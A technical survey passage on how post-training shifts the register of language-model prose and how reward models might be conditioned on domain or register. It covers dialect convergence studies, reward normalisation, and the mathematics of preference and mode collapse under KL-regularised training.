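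The tuned models used present participle clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations at one and a half to two times. GPT-4o used agentless passives about half as often as people. For each of these features, the base versions of Llama 3 were closer to the human rate, and larger models were no closer than smaller ones. GPT-4o also used words such as "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people did. The base models' texts were still distinguishable from human writing. A classifier using the grammatical features misclassified only 4.2% of all the models' texts, base and tuned, as human.

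These differences are striking because 500 words of human prose is a long example of the register to follow. Continuing a text is easier than inferring a register from a description, yet the tuned models moved towards dense, noun-heavy prose.

Tuned models also change the register of prose that people have written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays people wrote on their own, essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. People revising essays typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%. A change of topic can't easily explain such a shift in an edited essay, but the removal of first-person anecdotes might explain part of it.

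### Replies to different users, stage by stage

Instruction tuning has several stages, so comparing a base model with its finished version does not show which stage causes the shift. Kou and colleagues followed ten open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of post-training. They wrote 287 requests for advice and similar help in Standard American English, then reworded each in informal and formal standard English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

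A convergence ratio measured how far a model matched its user. The ratio is the difference in features between replies to the two versions of a request, divided by the difference between the requests. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and a ratio of 0 means they do not differ. The ratio excluded wording copied from the request.

In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling was 0.171 before post-training, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training with DPO. The ratio for informal English fell from 0.413 to 0.039 and then to 0.009. The 0.413 figure depends heavily on the format of the request. When the researchers wrote it as a transcript instead of a chat, the base model's ratio was only 0.023. The evidence about preference training is firmer because the format was the same before and after DPO. DPO lowered the ratio for informal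 English in all ten models and for British spelling in nine.

Post-training had changed the models' default register much more than their ability to use another one. When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies.

Kou and colleagues registered five main predictions before running the study, and three failed. They expected the gap between how much models match prestigious forms, such as British spelling, and how much they match stigmatised dialects to grow most during preference training. On OLMo-2-7B the gap shrank from 0.230 to 0.141 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.087 after DPO, and it shrank in the other nine models too. They also expected trained models to keep matching informal standard English while ignoring stigmatised dialects, but matching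 of informal English fell almost to zero as well. Both results suggest that post-training pushes replies to all informal users towards the same standard, rather than singling out speakers of stigmatised dialects.

The other failed prediction was about reversing the effect. Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on a smaller model, adding preference pairs in which the chosen reply matched the user's dialect. They predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of pairs, but adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on features the pairs had not covered. An effect appeared only at 60,000 pairs, a third of the training data. They had not originally planned to test that many.

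Training can treat language varieties unequally even when the resulting replies look identical. Kou and colleagues compared how DPO changed the probabilities of matching and standard replies with the same content. After they adjusted for the length and initial probability of the replies, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten models. Without the adjustment, nine models showed this preference and the largest OLMo-2 model showed the reverse. They added this test after registering their plan, and the analysis they had registered found a clear effect in only two models. Both analyses compare spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so they can't show that prestige is the cause.

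A low convergence ratio is not necessarily a fault, since a person might well reply formally to a casual request for legal advice. The study measures whether models adapt to the user, and Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether models should.

### A reward that selects a register

Kou and colleagues could see what each stage changed, but not how much reward an individual reply earned for its grammar. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured both in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged every pair in both orders. The reward was based on its verdicts on the quality of the arguments, with a penalty for length.

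The researchers compared the model's answers from its first and second passes through the dilemmas on 101 features, including grammar, layout and linking words. The answers became more prescriptive. The frequency of words such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, and the reward favoured these words more strongly than any other feature. "Thus" also became more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Across features, how strongly the reward favoured a feature correlated at 0.61 with how much that feature changed.

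The changes matched the reward only in part. Bullet points became more common although the reward slightly disfavoured them. Answers also grew longer, and the rise in "must" and "should", adjusted for length, was only 0.26 standard deviations. Training on artificial dilemmas produced most of the same changes, so the novels' prose was not the main cause.

This is the most direct evidence here that a reward for quality can also select a register, even when nobody intends it to. But the judge was the model itself, not a reward model fitted to pooled human choices, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The new register also did not bring better judgement. The model's advice became more direct, but its accuracy on a test of matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

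### Calibration to a source register

A model is calibrated to a source register if its texts have the same range of features as human texts written for the same kind of situation. For a single text and a single feature, the relevant quantity is

(rate in the text − average rate in the register) ÷ standard deviation within the register.

Suppose nominalisations average 20 per 1,000 words in news stories, with a standard deviation of 5, and 40 in research papers, with a standard deviation of 10. A text with 35 per 1,000 words is 3 standard deviations above the mean for news stories, which is very unusual, but only 0.5 below the mean for research papers, which is ordinary. A reward that penalised nominalisations everywhere would improve the text if it were a news story and damage it if it were a research paper. A reward model that takes register as an input could treat the two cases differently.

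Scores for single texts can't establish calibration on their own, because the variation between texts has to match too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore scales the average difference between model and human texts by the ordinary variation between consecutive passages of human text. It counts a model as failing if its texts are much more uniform than people's, even if its averages are right. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting human prose with three language models reduced variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, while mostly preserving the meaning.

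Calibration also requires a penalty for overshooting. When Kou and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching a user's dialect, its Singlish replies used the trained features at 2.59 times the user's rate, and dialect began to appear in replies to users of standard English. After they added pairs that penalised exaggerated dialect and dialect used with the wrong users, the Singlish rate fell to 0.79 times the user's, and almost no dialect appeared in ordinary replies to standard English. But replies in African American English used the features at only 0.17 times the user's rate, and the method failed three of its five preset criteria, including the one for calibration.

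The result of any such test depends on how narrowly the developer defines the register. For Biber and Conrad, a register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of experimental medical papers. A narrower definition gives more precise norms but leaves fewer human texts to estimate them from. With a broader definition, a model could match academic prose as a whole and still write methods sections that read like introductions.

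## Reward models conditioned on domain or register

A reward model can hold a news story and a research paper to different standards only if it has some way of telling which one it is scoring. The direct way is to give it a third input. Write the reward as r(x, y, c), where x is the prompt, y is the response, and c is a domain such as finance, a community such as the members of one forum, or a register. Developers train it with the usual loss and include c in both terms:

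−log σ(r(x, chosen, c) − r(x, rejected, c)).

A reward model conditioned on domain or register can fit data in which the same two responses have opposite labels. Suppose forum readers choose a blunt answer over a cautious one 80% of the time, and readers of a legal newsletter choose the cautious one 80% of the time. A pooled reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from each group gives the two answers equal scores, because the combined preferences split evenly. A conditional model can score the blunt answer about 1.4 higher for the forum and the cautious answer about 1.4 higher for the newsletter.

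The language model also needs c. If it doesn't receive c, and the prompt contains no hint of it, the best it can do is maximise the average of r over the possible values of c, which is another compromise between readers.

### Four designs

The simplest design is to train one reward model per domain. Meta's Llama 2, for example, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. This keeps each domain's standards fully separate, but each model learns only from its own domain's comparisons, and the developer has to run all of them during training.

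The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, gives that running cost as a reason to use a single reward model that reads c as text. The developers wrote a different system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) for each domain and put it before the material to be scored. They trained the reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. During reinforcement learning only the reward model received the domain prompt, so the language model had to infer from the query what would score well, which is easy for "write a poem" but impossible when the best answer depends on an audience the query doesn't mention.

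A mixture of experts lies between these two designs. Several scorers share most of a network, and a further component sets their weights:

r(x, y, c) = w₁(x, c) r₁(x, y) + w₂(x, c) r₂(x, y) + …

*PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of reinforcement learning, takes a helpfulness score and a safety score from two output layers of one reward model, ArmoRM, and combines them in fixed proportions such as 75 to 25. In a full mixture of experts, the proportions would change with the context, so the model could weight its experts differently for a eulogy and a press release. It still couldn't apply a standard that none of the experts had learned.

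The newest design replaces the label with written criteria. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called AC-GenRM that first writes a list of criteria for the request, then uses it to pick the better of two responses. The criteria might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. Here c is a short text that the judge writes for each prompt, so nobody has to list the domains in advance.

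UniCreative also conditions its reward much more crudely, by classing every task as long or short and deducting 5 points if the model plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one. The judge's verdict adds or subtracts only 2 points, so the planning rule can outweigh any difference in quality.

### Where the context comes from

Metadata is the easiest source of the context c. A forum post comes with the name of its forum, and a news article with its section. The user can also state the context, for example by asking for "a formal letter to my landlord". When neither is available, the system has to infer c from the prompt or from the user's earlier choices.

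A system that has to infer the context can fail in a new way, by judging well according to the standards of the wrong context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separated this failure from ordinary misjudgement. They assume that a prompt only partly reveals the user's intent, so they define the true value of a response as its average value over the contexts the user might have in mind, weighted by how likely each context is.

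Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate of it. If the true context is c and the system picks ĉ, then

|error| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term is the model's error when given the correct context, c. The second is the change in its estimate when it uses ĉ instead. In the example of the blunt and cautious answers, if the blunt one is truly 2 points better on the forum and the reward model estimates the gap at 1.5, its error with the correct context is 0.5. If the model mistakes the forum for the newsletter, where it estimates the gap at −1, its estimate falls by 2.5 and its total error is 3. The mistake would add no error if the model's estimate were the same for both contexts.

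The bound follows from simple algebra and doesn't show that adding context lowers the total error. With no context, the second term vanishes and all the error comes from judging. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is the following", which makes judging trivial but choosing the context as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between the two. Registers have the same trade-off, since a narrow register makes a text easier to judge but is harder to identify.

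GPT-4 Turbo wrote over 20,000 paired examples to test how well reward models judge completions in a given context. In each pair, the context alone determines which completion is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first completion is better if the essay should use nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it should consider the economics of the food industry. People who checked 100 samples of each type agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after further training that included these examples.

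| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Retrained model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, context given as criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversals, context given as a scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Responses written for different system prompts | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed after seeing the user's choice | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

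Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots, so its rows are the only ones in the table based on ordinary users' choices. A guessed context added less than two points there. The score in the last row is much higher, but its contexts contain information about the answer. These two rows suggest that choosing the context is now the harder part of the problem, at least when it must be guessed from only a single prompt and two candidate responses.

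A user's earlier choices are a better clue to what they prefer. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would, and then had it infer the profile from some of those labels. The retrained reward model scored 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo produced both the labels and the inferred profiles, which probably made the profiles easier to recover than a real person's tastes would be.

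Reward models can also ignore context in their input. The researchers added an instruction to rate poor responses above good ones, so a model that followed it would have contradicted the preferences of Chatbot Arena's users most of the time. The original model's ratings still matched those preferences in 64.8% of cases, and the retrained model's in 51.8%. A developer who adds a register label to the input therefore has to check that changing the label changes the scores.

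### Data from particular domains and communities

In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at creating domain-specific preference data. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 queries as an experienced practitioner in each of four fields (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art). For each field, they marked its own answer as better than those from the other fields, which produced 52,000 comparisons without any reader choosing between answers. The academic answers were the hardest to read and the entertainment answers the easiest, scoring 51 and 65 on a standard readability scale, though their lengths were almost the same. A reward model can fit these labels by learning to recognise ChatGPT's impression of an academic, without learning what academics like.

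Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, used votes from real Reddit readers to measure preference. They collected nearly 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits (Reddit's forums). Some of these forums cover the same subject but have different norms. For example, one history forum expects detailed answers with sources, and another has no such rule. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the researchers counted a comment as preferred if it had at least twice the votes of an earlier comment on the same post.

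Giving a reward model the subreddit's name raised its accuracy only slightly, by between 0.1 percentage points on science forums and 1.2 on forums about gender and sexuality. Accuracy stayed between 64% and 67% everywhere. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name adds little when the subreddit is already clear from the post. They found some support for this, since the advantage of a language model trained with the names shrank as the subreddit became easier to predict. But they estimate that even if a classifier's confidence about the subreddit rose from 1% to 100%, the model's odds of winning would fall by only about 10%.

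Including the subreddit's name made more difference to the writing. Kumar and colleagues trained one language model with DPO on the posts alone and another with the subreddit's name in front of each post. When asked which answer the community would upvote, GPT-4 chose the second model's answer in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the topic. Human judges preferred the second model's answer in 46.5% of cases and the first model's in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The margin was widest for a conservative politics forum, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results on history forums were mixed.

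Those figures warrant some caution because the judges were predicting a community's votes, and only 58% of them used the forum in question even occasionally. The benefit of conditioning looks clear when the two models are compared directly, but it nearly disappears when each is compared with a third model that had the names but no preference training. On finance questions, the model with names beat the third model 58.4% of the time, and the model without names did so 58.2% of the time.

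In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a larger resource for fiction alone. They took 43,827 pairs of stories from a subreddit where members write in response to prompts, and kept 2,480 later pairs for testing. Both stories in a pair had at least 10 votes, and the winner was posted after the loser. The longer story won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

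A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on these pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The best general-purpose chatbot tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time, and small open models used as judges agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Although standard reward models score near chance on WritingPreferenceBench, these results show that a reward model can learn a good deal about one community's taste in fiction if it has enough of that community's choices.

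Much of what the reward model learned did not carry over to other writing. On five other benchmarks, most of them made up of edited drafts and machine-written text, it scored 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. Fein and colleagues also used it to rank 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. People shown the stories it ranked first and last preferred the first only 56.4% of the time, a weak result for stories ranked so far apart.

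AC-GenRM, the judge that writes its own criteria, was trained partly on LitBench. Wei and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.7% on the test pairs, up from 68.8% before training. These scores are almost certainly accuracy at predicting Reddit votes. The caption describes them as agreement with commercial chatbots, but the chatbots' own scores match the ones Fein and colleagues measured against the votes. Most of the gain probably comes from the training pairs, since LitBench's own model reached 78% without any criteria, though it started from a different base model. In Fein and colleagues' tests, judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict scored 72%, against 78% for judges that didn't.

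### Why scores from different domains are not comparable

Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant, so a conditional reward model has a separate unknown constant for every combination of prompt and context. If the model assigns a score of 4 to a sonnet and 1 to a memo, the comparisons provide no evidence that the sonnet is better as a sonnet than the memo is as a memo.

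The gap between two responses' scores reflects how much annotators agree, which may not be what a developer wants it to measure. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred, so the gap widens as agreement increases. Gaps between recipes might be three times as wide as gaps between poems simply because people agree more about recipes. Whether these differences do any harm depends on how training uses the score.

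| Use of the score | Does an added constant matter? | Does the scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean, divide by its standard deviation | No | No |
| Subtract the group's mean only | No | Yes |
| Maximise the raw score with a fixed KL penalty | No, at the ideal solution | Yes |
| Add to another reward, then normalise within the group | No | Yes |
| Compare with a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes |
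| Pass through a sigmoid, then add to another reward | Yes | Yes |

The first row describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do scores of 101, 102 and 103 and scores of 10, 20 and 30, so offsets between domains do not affect the normalised scores.

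Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so three almost equally good poems produce as strong a training signal as three very unequal ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) avoids this by subtracting only the mean. Its reward is an estimated probability that a solution is correct, which has the same meaning for every problem. Fitting that probability requires an answer key, which fiction doesn't have.

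With a fixed KL penalty, the ideal trained model weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, but rescaling the rewards does. If β is 1, two responses that began equally likely end up at odds of 2.7 to 1 when their rewards differ by 1, and 20 to 1 when they differ by 3. A single β would thus allow much more change in domains where annotators agree, because reward differences are larger there.

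InternLM2's developers faced this problem directly, because they used a fixed penalty weight of 0.01 and did not normalise. They kept all scores between −5 and 5 by adding a term to the reward model's loss:

−(log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)).

The penalty is smallest when r is 0 and grows without limit towards either end of the allowed range. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, it removed the need to adjust other settings for each new reward model. It also pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, which fixes the unknown constant by convention. As a result, the average poem and the average program both score near zero, whatever their quality.

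*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that uses both thresholds and mixed rewards. It combines a writing reward model, trained on 200,000 human comparisons, with a checker that tests whether a response meets every explicit constraint. In the paper's example, where the prompt asks for a slogan of at most 15 words, a 16-word slogan scored 9.0 for writing and one that met the limit scored 8.9. A fixed penalty would require a developer to decide in advance how many points to deduct for a broken constraint in every genre.

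RLMR instead calculates the penalty from the group's scores. It lowers the scores of all responses that break a constraint by just enough that the best of them falls a set distance below the group's new average. Suppose three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and the distance is 1. The penalty is then 4, which leaves scores of 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5. Adding a constant to all three original scores would not change the penalty, so differences in offset between genres do not affect this step.

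RLMR's filtering step is vulnerable to differences in how the reward model scores each domain. It discards groups whose scores all lie above one fixed threshold or below another, because the model learns little from them. If the reward model scored poetry two points higher than everything else, poetry prompts would reach the upper threshold sooner and drop out of training. The filter also accounts for much of RLMR's improvement. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with fixed equal weights raised its score on a writing benchmark from 6.14 to 7.13, while RLMR raised it to 7.34 without the filter and 7.93 with it.

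A sigmoid can cause a less obvious problem. *DocReward* (2025), a reward model for the structure and style of professional documents, passes its score through a sigmoid before adding it to a measure of textual overlap. Raising the score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the result, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. If letters scored around 0 and reports around 4, the style reward would have almost no influence on reports.

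Developers can reduce these problems by standardising scores before combining them. *PoEM* subtracts each reward's mean over 36,000 responses and divides by its standard deviation. But a single mean for a whole reward model leaves the offsets between domains in place, so a conditional reward would need a separate mean and standard deviation for each domain.

Outside data can supply some of the missing information. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) noticed that reward models overrate the output of certain language models. They added a constant to an overrated model's scores so that its predicted win rate against a reference model matched the rate implied by Chatbot Arena's rankings. Retraining one reward model on the corrected comparisons raised its accuracy on a chat benchmark from 68.7% to 73.9%. Chatbot Arena pools the votes of all its users, so to calibrate scores for a particular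 register, a developer would need judgements from that register's readers, or human texts from it that answer the same prompts.

### How much of a preference is shared

The case for conditioning is weaker if good writing is mostly the same across domains. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, argue that human preferences include concepts that don't depend on the domain. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on comparisons from one domain while a second component is trained to distinguish that domain's texts from unlabelled texts in another. The network learns internal representations that make the two hard to separate, which removes the domain information that conditioning would add.

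Their theorem bounds the error in the new domain by the error in the old one plus a term proportional to the distance between the two sets of texts. It assumes a single true reward function for both domains, so the bound does not apply if readers in the two domains want different things.

Most of the experiments share the assumption that preferences do not differ between domains. In one, Wu and Choudhury translated Reddit comparisons from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese, and DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. In another, they rewrote the training comments in formal English and tested on the originals, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%. Both experiments kept the original votes as the correct answers. The results therefore show that a reward model can learn to apply the same preferences despite a change of language or formality, but they cannot show whether Korean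 readers, or readers of formal prose, would have voted the same way.

The fourth experiment used separate human ratings of short argumentative fragments and long student essays. A reward model trained on the fragment ratings was tested on the essays. Its rank correlation with the human essay scores was 0.508 without DIAL and 0.556 with it, compared with 0.855 for a model trained on essays. Training on fragments was therefore of some use for scoring essays, but much less than training on essays directly.

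Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found that reward models' good results on one dataset often failed to carry over to others, even within one nominal domain. They trained strong models on one dataset of helpfulness or harmlessness judgements, using labels produced by weaker models, and tested them on other datasets of the same kind. Their remedy keeps the model's internal representations close to their state before this training. With it, accuracy on new datasets was still 5.45 points below the ceiling set by correctly labelled data. The weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of that gap, and the other 5.2 points would have remained even with perfect labels from the original dataset.

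Those datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotation rules as well as in what people preferred, and Le and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. The gap therefore shows that a reward model that works on one kind of text may not work on another, but it does not establish that tastes differ.

ComPO's small gains in accuracy suggest that preferences have a large shared component, since reward models that weren't given the subreddit's name did almost as well as those that were. LitBench's results on other benchmarks suggest that the shared component is small. Both findings could hold if readers share basic standards, such as coherence and relevance, but differ in what else they want. In that case, a sensible design would learn the shared part from all the data and a correction for each domain from that domain's data.

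### Scarce data, wrong labels and stereotyped registers

Dividing readers into groups leaves fewer comparisons for each group. The history forums in ComPO supplied only 28,645 training pairs, compared with 706,981 for gender and sexuality, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may explain their mixed results on history. Expert judgements are even scarcer. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters judged just over 4,000 pairs of stories.

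One approach is to train in stages, as Cheng and colleagues did, first on general comparisons and then on comparisons from the domain. Another is to choose the data more carefully. Fein and colleagues found that training on their 43,827 clean pairs gave higher accuracy than training on 395,000 loosely filtered ones.

Adding synthetic comparisons is riskier. Li and colleagues added pairs on which several leading chatbots agreed, and their final judge matched the screenwriters on 68% of test pairs. But chatbot judgments are a doubtful substitute for the screenwriters' own. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each original pair in both orders, it agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about a third of the pairs. Training on pairs chosen for agreement among chatbots may bring back the general standard that the expert data was supposed to replace.

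The second objection is that the context label may be wrong. When Kumar and colleagues gave their language model the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic, GPT-4 rated the result better than the correctly labelled one in 41% to 48% of cases. The wrong labels did only moderate damage, probably because related communities have similar tastes. A system that is unsure of the context can also average over the possibilities. In the earlier example, a reward model that gave the forum a 60% chance and the newsletter 40% would estimate the gap at 0.5, which has the right sign and half the error of an estimate that confidently assumed the wrong context. The user can remove the uncertainty by stating the context.

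The most serious objection is that a conditional reward may teach stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model trained to please a community can pick up its prejudices, reinforce echo chambers and leave out members who disagree with the majority. Pooling votes within a subreddit also combines conflicting tastes, though on a smaller scale. A model may also stereotype a group's taste in style. If literary readers like figurative language a little more than other readers do, a language model that maximises their reward may fill every sentence with metaphors.

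A reward model that isn't conditioned on register can still favour one, as happened in the experiment on moral arguments by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues. An explicit label at least lets developers see which register they are rewarding and test it against human texts.

A better safeguard would be a reward that also penalises overshooting the register. Kou and colleagues tried this for dialect, with mixed results. No published system appears to calibrate a conditional reward to the range of human writing in each source register. ComPO comes closest, but it targets a community's votes, and members can favour comments quite unlike the ones they usually write. For now, the proposal is to combine existing parts: a context label like InternLM2's or ComPO's, comparisons from the register's own readers as in LitBench, scores normalised within each prompt, and a measure of distance from human texts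 like the one Nieth and colleagues used to evaluate finished models.

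## Why maximising even a correct reward narrows the outputs

Conditioning a reward on register can make it more accurate for each kind of text, but developers still train the language model to maximise it. Suppose that, for any two responses in a register, the reward gave the exact share of readers who prefer each. The trained model could still write almost the same thing every time, because of how the training objective turns rewards into probabilities.

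### The best model under the penalised objective

For a single prompt, standard preference optimisation maximises the average, over the model's own responses y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The quantity to average is then

−β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, turns it into one:

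π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The whole objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, so the best possible model is the one with zero KL divergence, which is π* itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula for π* as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

Z cancels in a comparison of two responses:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

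Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, and 60% of readers prefer a. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.405. The last factor in the formula is then 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is about 58 when β is 0.1. The table shows how often the ideal trained model gives a.

| | Reference gives both equally | Reference favours a, 80 to 20 | Reference favours b, 80 to 20 |
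|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

Only the 60% in the first row matches the split among readers. When β is small, the trained model almost always gives the response that a modest majority of readers prefer. When β is 1, the reference model's probabilities matter more, and a higher starting probability for b is enough to make the trained model give that less popular response most of the time.

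*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule for two outcomes, multiplying each outcome's reference probability by p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer that outcome. Some of the variation that training removes is harmless and worth keeping, such as a writer's interchangeable use of two synonyms. If 51% of choices favour one synonym, a model trained with a β of 0.01 from a reference that uses both equally often will use that synonym 98% of the time.

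### Preference collapse and a proposed correction

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take the readers' own proportions as the goal. They call a model "preference matching" if it gives each response with probability

exp(r(y)) / (the sum of exp(r) over all responses),

which is 60% for a in the example. The standard objective reaches this when β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, as no real language model does. In the extreme case the reference model almost never gives one of the responses, and the trained model almost never gives it either, however many readers want it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. Replacing the KL penalty with other common divergences doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model stays in the formula.

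Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of it in Llama-2-7B by sampling pairs of responses and computing the probability of each relative to the other. The reference model's figures clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since a longer text is usually far less probable. That makes the finding hard to interpret, because a long answer can be improbable even when the model often expresses the same opinion in many other wordings.

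Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), so a response earns more the less often the model gives it. To find it, they asked which regularisers R, as functions of a response's probability π, make preference matching optimal. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a differential equation,

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0,

and its solution is −log π plus terms that have no effect on the optimum. The earlier derivation gives a quick check. With β set to 1 and the reference model removed, the objective equals log Z − KL(π ‖ exp(r)/Z), so the best model is the preference-matching one. In the example it gives a 60% of the time whichever way the reference model leans.

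The average of −log π(y) is the entropy of the model's outputs, which measures how spread out they are. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus with an adjustable weight, but only a weight of 1 makes the model match the readers. A weight of 0.1 would bring a back to 98%. *Beyond RLHF* derives a related objective, the standard one plus an entropy term, by assuming that people's comparisons reflect a target language model instead of a reward.

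Applying the correction directly made the models' writing worse. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable and usually low when it reads naturally. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was about 2,344 after preference-matching training and about 7 after standard training. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48. The likely cause is the number of possible responses. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, and most sequences of them are nonsense. Even if each nonsensical sequence has a low reward, together they can take up much of the probability. Standard training prevents this by using the reference model, which gives these sequences little probability.

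A second version gives the entropy bonus only to responses with a high enough probability under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. To test it, the researchers compared the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses with the reward model's. The best setting reduced the divergence between the two by 13% to 30% for Llama-2-7B and by 19% to 41% for OPT-1.3B, depending on β. But at every setting the outputs had lower entropy than those from standard training, so the closer match didn't make the writing more varied. The outputs were also much longer. The preference data came from general dialogue, so the experiments don't show what would happen with fiction.

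### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the model that best satisfies the objective has a narrow range of outputs. If so, more computing power, better data or a better optimiser would only bring training closer to that model.

Their argument rests on the formula for the ratio of two responses' probabilities. If the reference model gives two texts equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a β of 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the ideal model produces the higher-scoring text more than 10^43 times as often. If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. An excellent kind of story that the reference model seldom writes therefore remains rare beside an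 equally excellent kind that it writes often.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In the example where the reference model produces b over a by 80 to 20, the two responses come out equally likely after training when β is about 0.29. At any higher value b is more likely, and at any lower value a is. With thousands of good responses, each pair would need its own β, so no single setting can balance them all. GX-Chen and colleagues use the condition that makes two responses equally likely to design a method that rescales the rewards of good responses.

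Changing the direction of the KL divergence does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward direction. The best model is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution can be narrow too. In the 60/40 example with an even reference, it gives a 89% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99% when β is 0.01. The forward penalty is gentler at the same β, but it also becomes extreme as β falls, and it also preserves the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded responses.

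The contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering applies to models that can't fit their target exactly, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The direction of the KL divergence could therefore still matter when training stops while the model is far from its target.

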